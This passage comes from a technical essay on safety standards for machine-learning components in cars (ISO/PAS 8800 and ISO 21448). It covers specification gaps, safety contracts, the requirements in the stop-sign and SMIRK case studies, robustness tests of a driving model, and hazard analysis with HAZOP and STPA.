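Nolte and colleagues prefer this definition to the one in the EU's AI Act, which is so broad that it might cover any sufficiently complex set of rules. The ISO definition covers everything that learns from data, as well as some older expert systems that draw logical inferences from a store of knowledge. It excludes programs that only follow predefined rules. In a car like the one in San Antonio, a neural network that interprets camera images would be an AI model, but a fixed rule about not slowing for stationary vehicles would not, although it can be just as dangerous.

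For these models, ISO proposes an account of what causes functional insufficiencies. It resembles the chain in ISO 21448 but starts inside the AI system. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) quotes the clause that sets it out. Something in the input, called the triggering condition, sets off a fault or a functional insufficiency, which results in an "AI error". This error can then spread to other parts of the AI system and to the rest of the car. A fault might be a defective memory chip that corrupts one of the network's internal numbers. With a functional insufficiency, the hardware and software work as designed, but the network still gives the wrong answer.

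The phrase "AI error" was therefore already in the 2024 text. The scope statement of the new series uses it in place of three older categories. The earlier use makes it a little more likely that this change is mainly one of wording rather than substance.

ISO/PAS 8800 also sorts the root causes. Mickle and Nelson (2025), in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a seminar for engineers, list three origins of a functional insufficiency in an AI model:

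- The data can be at fault, for example because of how the team collected them.
- The design can be at fault, including the way engineers optimised the model's parameters.
- The requirements can be insufficient.

ISO 21448 has only two categories, insufficient specifications and limited performance. Finer categories are useful because different causes need different remedies. A team with poor data needs to collect more, but more data will not help if the network is too small to learn a distinction or if the specification does not require the network to make it.

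It can be hard to tell which cause is responsible. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety analysis to identify AI errors and the faults and insufficiencies that cause them, but the most popular tools for explaining neural networks do not identify these causes. One of them, SHAP, ranks the features of an input by how much each contributed to the output, but this ranking does not show cause and effect.

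One study tested SHAP and a causal graph on a model that plans a car's path from camera images, using 1,996 real driving clips degraded in seven ways, such as by adding fog, rain or excess brightness. In matched cases where the model failed without any warning sign, SHAP ranked the actual disturbance among its top five features only 52.9% of the time. The causal graph, fitted to the same data, gave directed links but connected only three of the seven disturbances to changes in the planned path. A simple comparison of clean and degraded clips showed effects from all seven.

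The argument depends partly on how strictly one reads the standard. Priyadershi and colleagues take "cause" to mean something that an intervention would reveal, but acknowledge that a looser reading would allow more methods. The experiment is still worrying, because they had introduced the disturbances themselves and knew what to look for. An engineer investigating a real error has no list of disturbances to check, and a requirement that nobody wrote does not appear in the data.

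### An animal that nobody specified

*Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 by the safety-testing company UL Solutions, illustrates the chain with a class of animal missing from the training data. The details below are invented but follow the same chain.

Suppose a team specifies that its object detector must recognise cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. The designers would also want the car to brake for a deer, but nobody writes this down. The list of classes then goes into the dataset requirements, perhaps as a minimum number of labelled examples of each. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes dataset specifications of this type, which set minimum numbers of objects, traffic lights and signs, and the range of countries, weather and lighting that the recordings must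 cover.

Some of the recordings may show deer. The annotators have no label for deer, so they leave them unmarked. Training usually treats anything unmarked as background, so each time the detector reports a deer as an object, it is corrected as if it had made a mistake. Because of the gap in the specification, the detector learns to ignore deer, which is worse than having no deer in the data.

The test set uses the same list of classes, which omits deer, so a detector's score does not drop if it misses every deer in the set. The team may therefore correctly conclude that the detector meets every requirement.

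When a deer steps onto the road at dusk, its presence is the triggering condition. The detector reports nothing or the wrong kind of object, and the car may not brake. A wrong label could be less dangerous than none, because a car that classifies the deer as a pedestrian will at least slow down, though its estimate of how fast the animal can move may be badly wrong.

The same crash could result from a flaw in the dataset rather than the specification if the specification had listed deer but the collection team had driven only in cities. The two cases would look identical to someone watching the crash, but engineers can sometimes tell them apart.

 

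*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) describes a method that groups the images a neural network gets wrong, so that an engineer can look through each group for a common cause. Some groups pointed to an incomplete training set. For a network that classifies gaze direction, one group consisted of eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the researchers had not defined a class. More images of such eyes would not have helped, because the network had no correct class to choose. The paper advises engineers to look for a missing class before retraining.

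ISO/PAS 8800 addresses gaps in data with a procedure called dataset safety analysis. As Mickle and Nelson describe it, engineers first establish what the AI system is for and which inputs it should handle. Then they look for insufficiencies in the dataset that matter for safety, work out their causes and consequences, and write dataset requirements to prevent or mitigate them. They must be able to update each requirement when a new scenario exposes an insufficiency, and to trace it to an AI safety requirement.

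Dataset analyses check for completeness and representativeness, among other properties. These are roughly whether the dataset contains everything it should and whether it does so in realistic proportions. Both are judged against the input space, the set of inputs that the AI element is expected to handle. If the input space contains no animals, a dataset without animals counts as complete. The analysis can show that a team forgot to collect data in the countryside, but if the team left deer out of the input space, the analysis will reveal this only if someone questions the input space as well.

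### From vehicle requirements to AI requirements

Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800, on deriving AI safety requirements, is the clause that deals most directly with specifications. Mickle and Nelson summarise its first objective as a complete and consistent set of requirements that is sufficient for AI safety. This objective is compatible with models that human knowledge does not completely define, because the requirements do not have to give the correct output for every input. Burton considers specifying every output infeasible for all but the most trivial uses of machine learning, and instead proposes constraints on the model's behaviour, which may tolerate a limited amount of error.

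Engineers begin with the requirements that the rest of the vehicle places on the AI system, the definition of the input space, and a list of general properties such as robustness. They refine these into requirements for the application, and refine them again as testing and operation reveal weaknesses. They must also state the system's limitations over its input space and report any insufficiencies to the team responsible for the surrounding system.

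One reason to refine a requirement is that nobody may be able to calculate an AI system's probability of error over such a complex input space. Mickle and Nelson's example is a requirement that the chance of missing a nearby pedestrian twice in a row stay below one in a million per hour. The refined version combines a measurable criterion (no such double miss in a stated number of hours of driving) with qualitative evidence that the pedestrians in the data were diverse enough. BSI, the British standards body, has published a longer example on traffic signs.

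*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) works through a derivation for a hands-free driving system. In the hazard it considers, the car is on a road that resembles a motorway and runs close to one, but is outside the ODD. The software wrongly locates the car on the motorway and offers hands-free driving, and the driver accepts. The ISO 26262 analysis assigned no safety integrity level because the driver remains responsible, but the SOTIF analysis found a risk that needed further assessment.

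In one example, the single vehicle-level requirement is that the system use diverse sensing to make sure the car is within its operational design domain. This leads to nine requirements for the software that checks this. For instance, the software's accuracy must not fall by 1% or more when the GPS position is off by 5 m, and if its confidence drops below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow within 100 milliseconds.

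Another of the nine requirements shows how easily an insufficiency can enter at this stage. The software must classify the car's position correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also compute its confidence at least five times a second. If it classifies the position five times a second too, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and the 99% figure would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong. A team that tested only against the percentage could therefore accept software that makes 1,800 times as many false classifications as the hourly limit allows. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the list as a proof of concept, so its numbers are only illustrative, but real requirements can contain the same kind of mismatch.

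### Burton's safety contract

Burton gives requirements of this kind a general form, the safety contract, which earlier work had introduced:

∀ *i* ∈ *I*: *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

*I* is the set of all inputs, and *M*(*i*) is the machine-learning system's output for an input *i*. *A* stands for the assumptions about the environment and the rest of the car, and *G* for the guarantees the output has to meet. The formula means that the output meets the guarantees for every input that meets the assumptions. For example, the assumptions might be that the camera lens is clean and the car is on a mapped road, and the guarantee might be that the system reports every pedestrian within 50 m.

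Nobody can prove this for every possible input to a camera, and a learned model will almost certainly violate it somewhere. Burton therefore adds a probabilistic version, in line with the acceptance criteria of ISO 21448. Let *P*(*i*) be the probability that input *i* occurs in the ODD. The system is acceptably safe if

[Σ *P*(*i*) over inputs that satisfy *A* and *G*] / [Σ *P*(*i*) over inputs that satisfy *A*] ≥ *AC*

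The left side is the probability that the output meets the guarantees, given that the input meets the assumptions. *AC* is the lowest acceptable probability.

Calculating a failure rate requires knowing *P*, which describes how often every kind of input occurs on the road, including rare combinations that nobody has recorded. Burton concludes that engineers can never characterise *P* perfectly for something as complex as automated driving, so any failure rate they calculate is an approximation.

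Suppose *AC* is 99.95%, and a detector meets its guarantee for 99.999% of ordinary inputs but only 90% of inputs that show a pedestrian in dark clothing at night. If these difficult inputs make up 0.1% of the total, the detector meets its guarantee 99.989% of the time and passes. If they make up 1%, the figure falls to 99.899% and the detector fails. Whether the same detector passes therefore depends on the estimate of how common the difficult inputs are.

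In practice, engineers count the failures in a sample of inputs and use the measured rate to estimate the true failure rate. This treats every input in the sample as equally likely, so Burton recommends choosing inputs that reflect the distribution expected in the ODD, but engineers do not know that distribution.

Even if *P* were known perfectly, a system could satisfy a contract that is itself insufficient. For example, a system could score 100% and still hit every deer it met if the contract left deer out of either its assumptions or its guarantees. A statement of the form "if *A*, then *G*" is true whenever *A* is false. If the assumptions say that only the listed kinds of road user appear, and deer are not listed, an image of a deer violates them, so the contract holds for that image whatever the detector does. In the probabilistic version, the image is excluded from both sums. If the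 guarantees mention only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, a detector that ignores the deer still satisfies them.

The threshold can also be wrong, as can the way the guarantee counts errors. If each input is a single image, the formula doesn't distinguish isolated failures from consecutive ones, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima's braking example showed that this difference can matter a lot. Burton suggests limits on successive errors as one possible guarantee.

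Burton considers it essential to assuring safety to argue that the requirements are free from significant specification insufficiencies and that the assumptions are valid and stay valid in operation, but leaves both arguments outside the paper. That is reasonable for one paper, but it means the mathematics addresses only whether a model meets its contract, not whether the contract is adequate, which is the problem in the deer example.

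### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to other standards

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to the standards for the whole vehicle. This is reasonable because a neural network cannot injure anyone by itself, and a missed pedestrian has different consequences in a parking aid than in a motorway system.

Work on the AI element presupposes that someone has already analysed the vehicle and written requirements for the element. Werling and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and other verifiable targets, and assigned these to the AI component. In their view, following ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 does not produce such targets for level 3 systems.

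The breakdown is difficult because the risk target and the detector's performance have different units. The target is a number of accidents per hour or per kilometre, while the detector is measured by the share of pedestrians it misses. To connect them, a team has to know how often pedestrians are in the car's path, how misses cluster in time, how often the radar detects what the camera misses, and what the brakes can still achieve. In the hands-free example, Abbaspour and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.80 without calculating it from an acceptable risk. They propose to measure the remaining risk in tests, compare it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and raise the threshold to, say, 0.85 if the risk is too high. That can work for a threshold, but a class of object that nobody has listed has no value to adjust.

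More generally, Nolte and colleagues criticize ISO/PAS 8800 for demanding traceability from system-level safety to AI-specific safety without giving specific guidance on how to achieve it. The criticism is fair. Clause 9 does contain a method for deriving AI safety requirements, which ISO lists among the document's contributions, but the method starts from requirements already assigned to the AI system. The hard step is getting from system-level safety to those requirements.

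Nolte and colleagues suggest specifying how the vehicle should behave and deriving the AI requirements from that. In their example of a pedestrian between parked vehicles, the vehicle-level analysis shows that the specification does not mention occluded areas. If learned models handle perception and decisions, their input space has the same gap. One remedy is to require that the training data contain labelled occluded areas. An engineer who looked only at the detector's error rate would have no reason to ask for these labels. Nolte and colleagues call their approach a starting point and say that nobody has yet fully connected it to the needs of AI development.

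ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on machine learning without going into specific methods such as deep neural networks. Nolte and colleagues note that systems that keep learning while in use may be subject to other requirements.

ISO said it set no detailed requirements on acceptable risk partly because AI changes so quickly. That caution seems justified, since detailed rules written for the object detectors of 2024 might fit today's systems badly. But general principles can also become outdated. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), which examines large language models in vehicles, finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for these models. One of its concerns is value alignment, meaning whether a model acts in line with human values. ISO/PAS 8800 devotes only a few short sections to this. Mickle and Nelson explain that the document uses "safety" as ISO 26262 does,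 to mean the absence of physical harm, and leaves the wider questions aside.

Because of these limits, ISO/PAS 8800 gives the team in the deer example no separate hazard analysis in which it might discover the risk from deer. If the vehicle-level engineers overlooked that risk, the requirements they pass to the AI team will have the same gap. Clause 9 does require the AI team to report insufficiencies back to the vehicle level, so a developer who notices unlabelled deer in the recordings has a way to report the problem.

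## What does a safety requirement for a learned component look like?

BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows step by step how engineers can derive such requirements. It takes a stop-sign detector for an automated car on UK roads through one round of development under ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins is a safety researcher at the University of York and a member of the BSI committee that follows ISO's work on these standards.

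### From missed signs to camera frames

The detector works on images from a video camera. Software first cleans up each image and can reject one that is too dark or too noisy. The detector then draws a box around every sign it finds and labels the sign's type. Other software combines these results with information from other sources into a list of nearby objects, which the car uses to decide whether to brake.

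A safety analysis of the whole vehicle first sets the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs the car will meet in that distance gives the acceptable chance of missing any single sign. Hawkins gives no values, but if, for example, the car may miss one sign per 1,000 miles and meets 200, the chance of missing any one sign must be no higher than 0.5%.

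Werling and colleagues doubt that the existing standards can provide such a target for a level 3 system, but the example takes the target as given. Hawkins also assigns the analysis to ISO 26262, which is surprising because ISO 21448 covers signs missed without any fault.

The detector has many chances to find each sign. At 30 mph, a car covers 80 m in about 6 seconds, so a camera that takes 10 images a second captures the sign about 60 times. Hawkins therefore states the requirement in frames (single images). It depends on how many detections the decision software needs, how fast the car may be going and how well it brakes on a bad road. The analysis leads to three requirements:

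- The detector must find stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames where a sign is within 80 m.
- It must rarely report a stop sign that does not exist, because a car that stops for nothing may cause a rear-end collision.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position, because a misplaced sign can seem to apply to the wrong road.

The example names the factors behind these figures but does not include the calculations.

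### From frames to training data

Developers need a quantity they can compute from labelled images. Hawkins uses mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that reflects how many of the real signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how closely its boxes overlap the true ones. The detector must score at least 0.90 and maintain that score across a simplified list of variations in rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden.

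This one score is used in place of all three requirements, so the team has to justify that 0.90 is high enough to satisfy them. That includes working out what a given overlap between boxes means in metres on the road. Hawkins explains that this justification is necessary but does not provide it, so the example never shows how 0.90 relates to the permitted number of missed signs.

The dataset must meet five requirements. Its images must resemble those from the car's own camera and show only signs found on UK roads. Each box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. All types of sign in the UK regulations must appear equally often. The images must cover each viable combination of the listed conditions.

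The available data do not fit these requirements well. The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, all from German roads. Hawkins removes the signs that the UK does not use, but the data still lack British signs that Germany does not use. The listed conditions can be combined in 1,728 ways. Some combinations are not viable, but one image of each for all 43 types would take about 74,000 images. The collection has too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic rain and glare with generative AI, and fog with simple mathematical models.

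The data also contains too few warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so Hawkins merges them into one class. This balances the data, but the detector can no longer tell one animal warning from another. That probably matters little for braking. Still, the engineers responsible for the vehicle would need to know that the team has changed what the component can do in order to satisfy a requirement on its data.

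People who took no part in development assemble a separate set of images for the final test. They add combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Engineers also add artificial haze to find the level at which the detector fails. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. The example does not relate this level to the "high" fog in the requirement. It also includes no measurements of human drivers, although the test is supposed to show that the detector copes with fog at least as well as a competent human driver.

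The team has to report this haze limit to the vehicle engineers, who could respond by restricting the car to thinner fog.

### How a detector could pass and still miss signs

If the detector misses a sign in 5% of frames and each miss is independent of the others, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. A car that captures each sign in dozens of frames would almost never miss one completely.

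But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever confuses the detector in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. In the extreme case, a detector misses one sign in twenty in every frame and always finds the other nineteen. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, this detector also scores 95%. The car runs the missed sign unless a map or another sensor reveals it. In the invented example with 200 signs, the car would miss 10 per 1,000 miles, when the limit was one.

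The problem arises because the vehicle analysis limits the chance of missing a whole sign, while the resulting requirement limits only the share of missed frames. The wording permits, but does not require, applying the 95% to each sign separately, which would exclude this detector.

Hawkins nearly closes the gap by mentioning that the system architect can specify how many frames of detection the car needs for each sign, but none of the numbered requirements includes such a figure or limits consecutive misses. The requirement to maintain the score in varied conditions helps only if one of the listed conditions causes the misses. A detector that missed all badly damaged signs would do poorly on images of damaged signs, but one that failed against a particular background might go unnoticed. The data requirements also do not call for video sequences, which a team needs to measure runs of misses.

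A requirement in the list by Abbaspour and colleagues has a similar strength and weakness. The accuracy of their software, which checks whether a car is inside its ODD, must not differ by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads. Testing this would expose errors concentrated in one of the named conditions, but not errors whose cause nobody had named.

A later step, which the example doesn't reach, could catch the faulty sign detector. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to validate the AI system as part of the larger system, where a count of missed signs per 1,000 miles would soon reveal the fault.

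Every frame also counts equally toward the 95% figure. A frame taken 5 m from the sign, when it is too late to brake, counts as much as one taken at 70 m. If the car waits at the sign with the sign still in view, the camera records many easy frames that raise the percentage.

The requirement on false detections has a different problem, which is that its wording is ambiguous. Where no stop sign exists, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean at least three things:

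- Taken literally, the detector may report a non-existent sign in up to 99% of frames, which would be absurd.
- The detector must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames. This is probably what Hawkins intends. At 10 frames a second, it still allows almost 360 false detections an hour, so other software would have to filter them out.
- The 99% refers to the detector's own confidence. In that case, the detector must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence, but it may report one with 98% confidence as often as it likes.

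Two teams could build very different detectors from this sentence, and each could pass its own tests. The 1.2 m requirement is clear but too strict because, like the 1 m limit that Werling and colleagues criticised, it allows no exceptions.

The example is still useful despite these flaws. Hawkins presents it as one iteration of a process that a real project would repeat many times, and readers can find the flaws only because the requirements are explicit.

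### SMIRK and the five-frame rule

Hawkins had already helped to write the kind of rule that the stop-sign example lacks. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) required that an automated car's detector miss no object in more than one of five frames. The next component in their design ignored changes that lasted only one frame, so an isolated miss would do no harm. They could not test the rule because they lacked the software pipeline needed.

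Gauerhof and colleagues' data requirements were easier to check. When they compared a public collection of street videos with these requirements, they found no British pelican crossings, fog, running pedestrians or people with umbrellas. In most images, the pedestrians were also much closer than 50 m, the distance at which the car had to decide whether to stop.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) adapts these requirements for SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. It uses a draft of ISO 21448 and a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning. The software and the entire safety case are also published, so readers can compare the requirements with the results.

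SMIRK's detector must identify at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m and miss no more than 7% within 50 m. In the final tests, the complete system identified 94.4% and missed 3.2%. The system must also locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm.

The five-frame rule allows the detector to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of sequences of five images, but the table of results uses a limit of 3%. The discrepancy may be just a slip, but the complete system broke the rule in 2.3% of sequences, so it passes only under the table's limit. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the system met every requirement.

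The extra misses came mainly from SMIRK's anomaly detector, a safety feature that rejects images unlike the training data to prevent braking for objects such as traffic cones. Without the detector, only 0.13% of sequences broke the five-frame rule. Adding it raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 m from 210 to 2,972, and all the additional misses occurred within 50 m, where a miss matters most.

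About 92% of the additional misses involved men. The only man in the final test data was a construction worker, and the training data contained none. The anomaly detector was therefore roughly meeting its requirement to reject input that did not resemble the training data. But another requirement was to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. The two requirements conflict for any person who looks unlike the people in the training data. This is a clear example of an insufficiency of specification, although Borg and colleagues do not describe it as one.

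They also tested the complete braking system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, four of them with the construction worker. The system began braking at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 m ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h), and braking barely reduced the speed before impact. The scenario counted as a pass because the test required only that the car start to brake. A better detector could not have prevented the collision. As with the pedestrian between parked vehicles, someone has to decide whether the car should have been going that fast.

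Much of the safety case depends on SMIRK's narrow ODD, which is a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. A person who has fallen onto the road is outside the specification. The simulator also limited the variety of people, since all the children in its catalogue were boys and all the road workers were men. Borg and colleagues acknowledge these restrictions and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

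### Tracing a number back to the hazard

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is more recent and shows more fully where the numbers come from. Its example is a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway at 31 m/s (112 km/h). Burton, who proposed the probabilistic version of the safety contract, is a co-author.

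The probability that the whole system lets the car leave the safe area must be less than 1 in 100 million per hour. A limit for perception is derived from this requirement. The estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row. The lane detector also must not go 94 frames in a row without detecting a marking. At the 100 frames a second implied by the figures, these limits are about 1.4 and 0.9 seconds.

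Shahbeigi and colleagues write the component's requirements using a template with fields for the operating context, the condition, the quantity to measure, its limit, the number of frames, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence in the result. For a stop sign, a requirement might read, "On UK roads in daylight, when a stop sign is on the planned path, the detector must report it in at least three consecutive frames before the car is within 50 m, with a failure probability of at most 0.5% per sign." The numbers are invented, but a detector that misses 5% of signs would fail this requirement.

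The last step is to turn the component's requirements into minimum scores for the model. The lane detector needs an accuracy of at least 0.889. Its recall, the share of real markings it finds, must exceed 0.910. Its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, must exceed 0.995.

This step is less convincing. Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that errors can persist because successive images are similar, so they include a factor that makes errors grow by 5% from frame to frame. They calculate a minimum accuracy of 0.973, then lower it to 0.889 to account for test results and for other safeguards in the car, but they quantify neither. This change roughly quadruples the allowed error rate, from 2.7% to 11.1%.

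Another limit seems to be based on the assumption that misses are independent. It allows the detector to find no marking in up to 79.8% of frames. Multiplying 0.798 by itself 94 times gives about 6 in 10 billion, the same failure probability as in the accuracy calculation. If misses cluster, 94 misses in a row could be far more likely. The paper leaves the full derivations to later work, which may resolve this.

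Shahbeigi and colleagues are more persuasive on systematic failures. Some inputs may make a model fail every time, and they argue that no probability limit can deal with such failures. Instead, developers must eliminate them and repeat the safety process if validation reveals any reproducible failure. Under this rule, a detector that misses a particular stop sign in every frame would be unacceptable even if its overall score were 99%. However, the rule can only apply to failures that someone has found.

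### Driving models without a sign detector

All these requirements apply to a component with a defined task, such as finding signs or lane markings. An end-to-end driving model has no such component. Developers train it as a whole to produce the car's path directly from camera images. If it recognises stop signs, it does so somewhere among billions of internal numbers and need not output a detection, so engineers cannot require it to detect a stop sign in 95% of frames.

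Developers can still specify what the car should do, such as stopping before the line at every stop sign. This fits Nolte and colleagues' suggestion to start with the vehicle's behaviour. But a requirement on behaviour alone leaves out the steps through which ISO/PAS 8800 turns a vehicle requirement into requirements for a detector and its data. If the car runs a stop sign, it is also harder to tell whether the model failed to detect the sign or detected it and planned the wrong path.

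*When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, June 2026) instead sets limits on the conditions in which the model may drive. It tests Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model with 10 billion parameters. Such a model takes in images and produces both a path and an explanation in words, such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead". Safety standards do not yet cover these models, so the paper uses ISO 21448 as the closest available framework.

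They took 1,996 clips of real driving and altered each in eight ways: four levels of random noise, darkening, brightening and two levels of fog. This gave 15,968 tests. For each type of driving situation, they looked for the highest noise level at which the average error in the path stayed within 15% of the error on the clean images. They also measured how far each alteration moved the planned path, and sorted the results into six severity bands. This part covered only the 5,443 tests in which the model's explanation changed, because the path moved about five times as far in those as in the rest.

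| Situation | Clips | Average error on clean images | Highest noise level within the limit | Share of changed-explanation tests in the two most severe bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 | 3.3% |
| Right turn | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 | 6.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 | 8.8% |
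| Stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 | 11.8% |
| Moving slightly to the right | 7 | 1.94 m | 30 | 13.6% |

The noise limit for all clips together was 50. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single limit is too strict for some situations and may be too loose for others. They also found that the model tolerated the strongest noise in the test at a stop signal, but severe failures there were about four times as common as in lane keeping. A plausible reason is that an error at a signal can make the car go when it should stop, whereas a small error in lane keeping shifts the path only slightly. They therefore propose that an ODD specification include both a noise limit and the share of severe failures for each situation.

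The case for separate noise limits is fairly weak. Among the clips with a classified situation, the average error at the strongest noise level was 2.214 m and the permitted error was 2.209 m, so a difference of half a centimetre determined whether the overall limit was 50 or 70. The stop-signal limit was 70 in only 56% of random resamples of the clips. The 15% rule also allows a larger increase in error in situations where the model performs worse, about 37 cm at stop signals compared with 20 cm in lane keeping.

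The difference in severity seems more reliable. The model changed its explanation in about a quarter of the tests in both situations, so severe failures were also about four times as common as a share of all tests. But the severity bands describe how far the path moved, and the study did not record collisions or broken traffic rules. A large shift at a signal could mean the car ran a red light or stopped at a green one.

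Earlier tests of such models mostly reported average performance. DriveBench (2025), which Priyadershi and Frtunikj discuss, tested 12 vision-language models under 17 input conditions. With degraded images, the models relied more on patterns learned from text than on what the images showed. A sensible explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model has seen the stop sign. In the Alpamayo tests, errors were larger when the explanation changed, but the amount of text that changed had almost no relation to the size of the errors. Detecting the change also required a clean version of the same image, which a car driving through fog does not have.

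Priyadershi and Frtunikj do not specify what share of severe failures would be acceptable, and they tested only one model on one dataset. Their method also measures deterioration relative to the model's performance on clean images. If the model ran one stop sign in twenty in clear weather, those failures would be part of the baseline, and neither number would reflect them.

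## How do engineers look for hazardous scenarios nobody has thought of?

Engineers can only write requirements for things they have thought of, such as stop signs. ISO 21448 also calls for a search for dangerous scenarios that are missing from their lists. It sorts all scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
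|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers aim to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria. Finding a scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, which doesn't make the car safer. The scenario moves to area 1 only when engineers change the car or restrict where and how it may drive.

The San Antonio crash doesn't fit this scheme well. Ford had written a rule about encountering stationary vehicles at high speed, so its engineers had evidently thought of that scenario, and searching for new ones would have added little. The open question was whether hands-free driving was acceptable under that rule, and someone has to answer such questions before a scenario can be classified as hazardous or not.

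### The loop from clause 5 to clause 13

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe how the clauses of ISO 21448 fit together. The invented team that forgot about deer might go through them as follows:

- Clause 5, specification and design: The team describes the function, its ODD and its design. It lists cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians as things to detect.
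- Clause 6, hazards: The team looks for dangerous things the vehicle might do, such as failing to brake for an obstacle, without yet asking why. It can drop a behaviour if every resulting hazard is generally controllable or harmless. For the rest, it sets acceptance criteria. This analysis has to look beyond the ODD.
- Clause 7, insufficiencies and triggering conditions: The team works back to possible causes, such as poor light. Somebody may notice here that the list contains no animals.
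- Clause 8, modification: If the risk is too high, the team improves the system, restricts it or arranges for the driver to take over. It then updates the specification and returns to clause 5.
- Clause 9, test strategy: The team chooses test methods and validation targets, and justifies why passing would show that the car meets the acceptance criteria.
- Clause 10, known scenarios: The team tests the sensors, the planning software and the actuators, then the complete system, in the hazardous scenarios it has identified.
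- Clause 11, unknown scenarios: The team looks for further scenarios, for instance by exploring real roads and running long tests with a fleet. A test car may meet a deer.
- Clause 12, release: The team reviews the evidence, argues that the function is safe enough and makes a recommendation on release.
- Clause 13, operation: The manufacturer monitors cars in use and checks whether its estimate of the residual risk was accurate. Problems that it finds go back into the process.

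Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that if the risk fails the criteria at any step before release, the team goes back to clause 8 and then has to repeat the hazard analysis, because changing the system can create new hazards. For example, if the team makes the car brake for any unidentified object the size of a deer, it may also brake for a large sheet of plastic blowing across a motorway when traffic is close behind.

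In the 2021 draft of ISO 21448, the titles of clauses 10 and 11 referred to "known hazardous scenarios (Area 2)" and "unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3)". The final titles refer only to "known scenarios" and "unknown scenarios". The wider wording makes sense for clause 11 in particular, since nobody can tell in advance whether an unknown scenario is hazardous.

### Searching on paper

Two methods need no car or simulator, so a team can use them as soon as it has a draft specification.

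In a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), engineers combine each specified behaviour with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply the guide words to "braking for a stationary vehicle ahead" and derive deviations in which the car stops braking when it should continue, brakes too gently or brakes too hard. For each deviation, the engineers ask who could get hurt.

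HAZOP starts from the specified behaviour, so it mainly finds ways to violate an existing requirement. If the specification allows 50 km/h past parked vehicles, the team uses the guide words to consider a car that goes faster or slower. An alert engineer may point out that 50 km/h is itself too fast, but the method does not require this. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore treat the safety of the specified behaviour as a separate part of the hazard analysis.

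System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better at finding missing requirements. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises its four steps. Analysts define which losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could come about. A control action, such as a command to brake, can be unsafe in four ways:

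- The controller does not give it when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it causes a hazard.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It lasts too long or stops too soon.

The method covers accidents in which every component works correctly. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes how analysts use its results to derive new safety requirements.

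An STPA analysis of the San Antonio crash might start with the cruise control's command to slow down. Failing to give this command is unsafe at 75 mph with a stopped car ahead. The analysts then ask why the command could be absent, and find the 65 mph rule. They also ask why the driver might not brake instead, and find a hands-free mode and an owner's manual that does not mention the rule. They might then add a requirement that hands-free driving must not be available at speeds where the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles.

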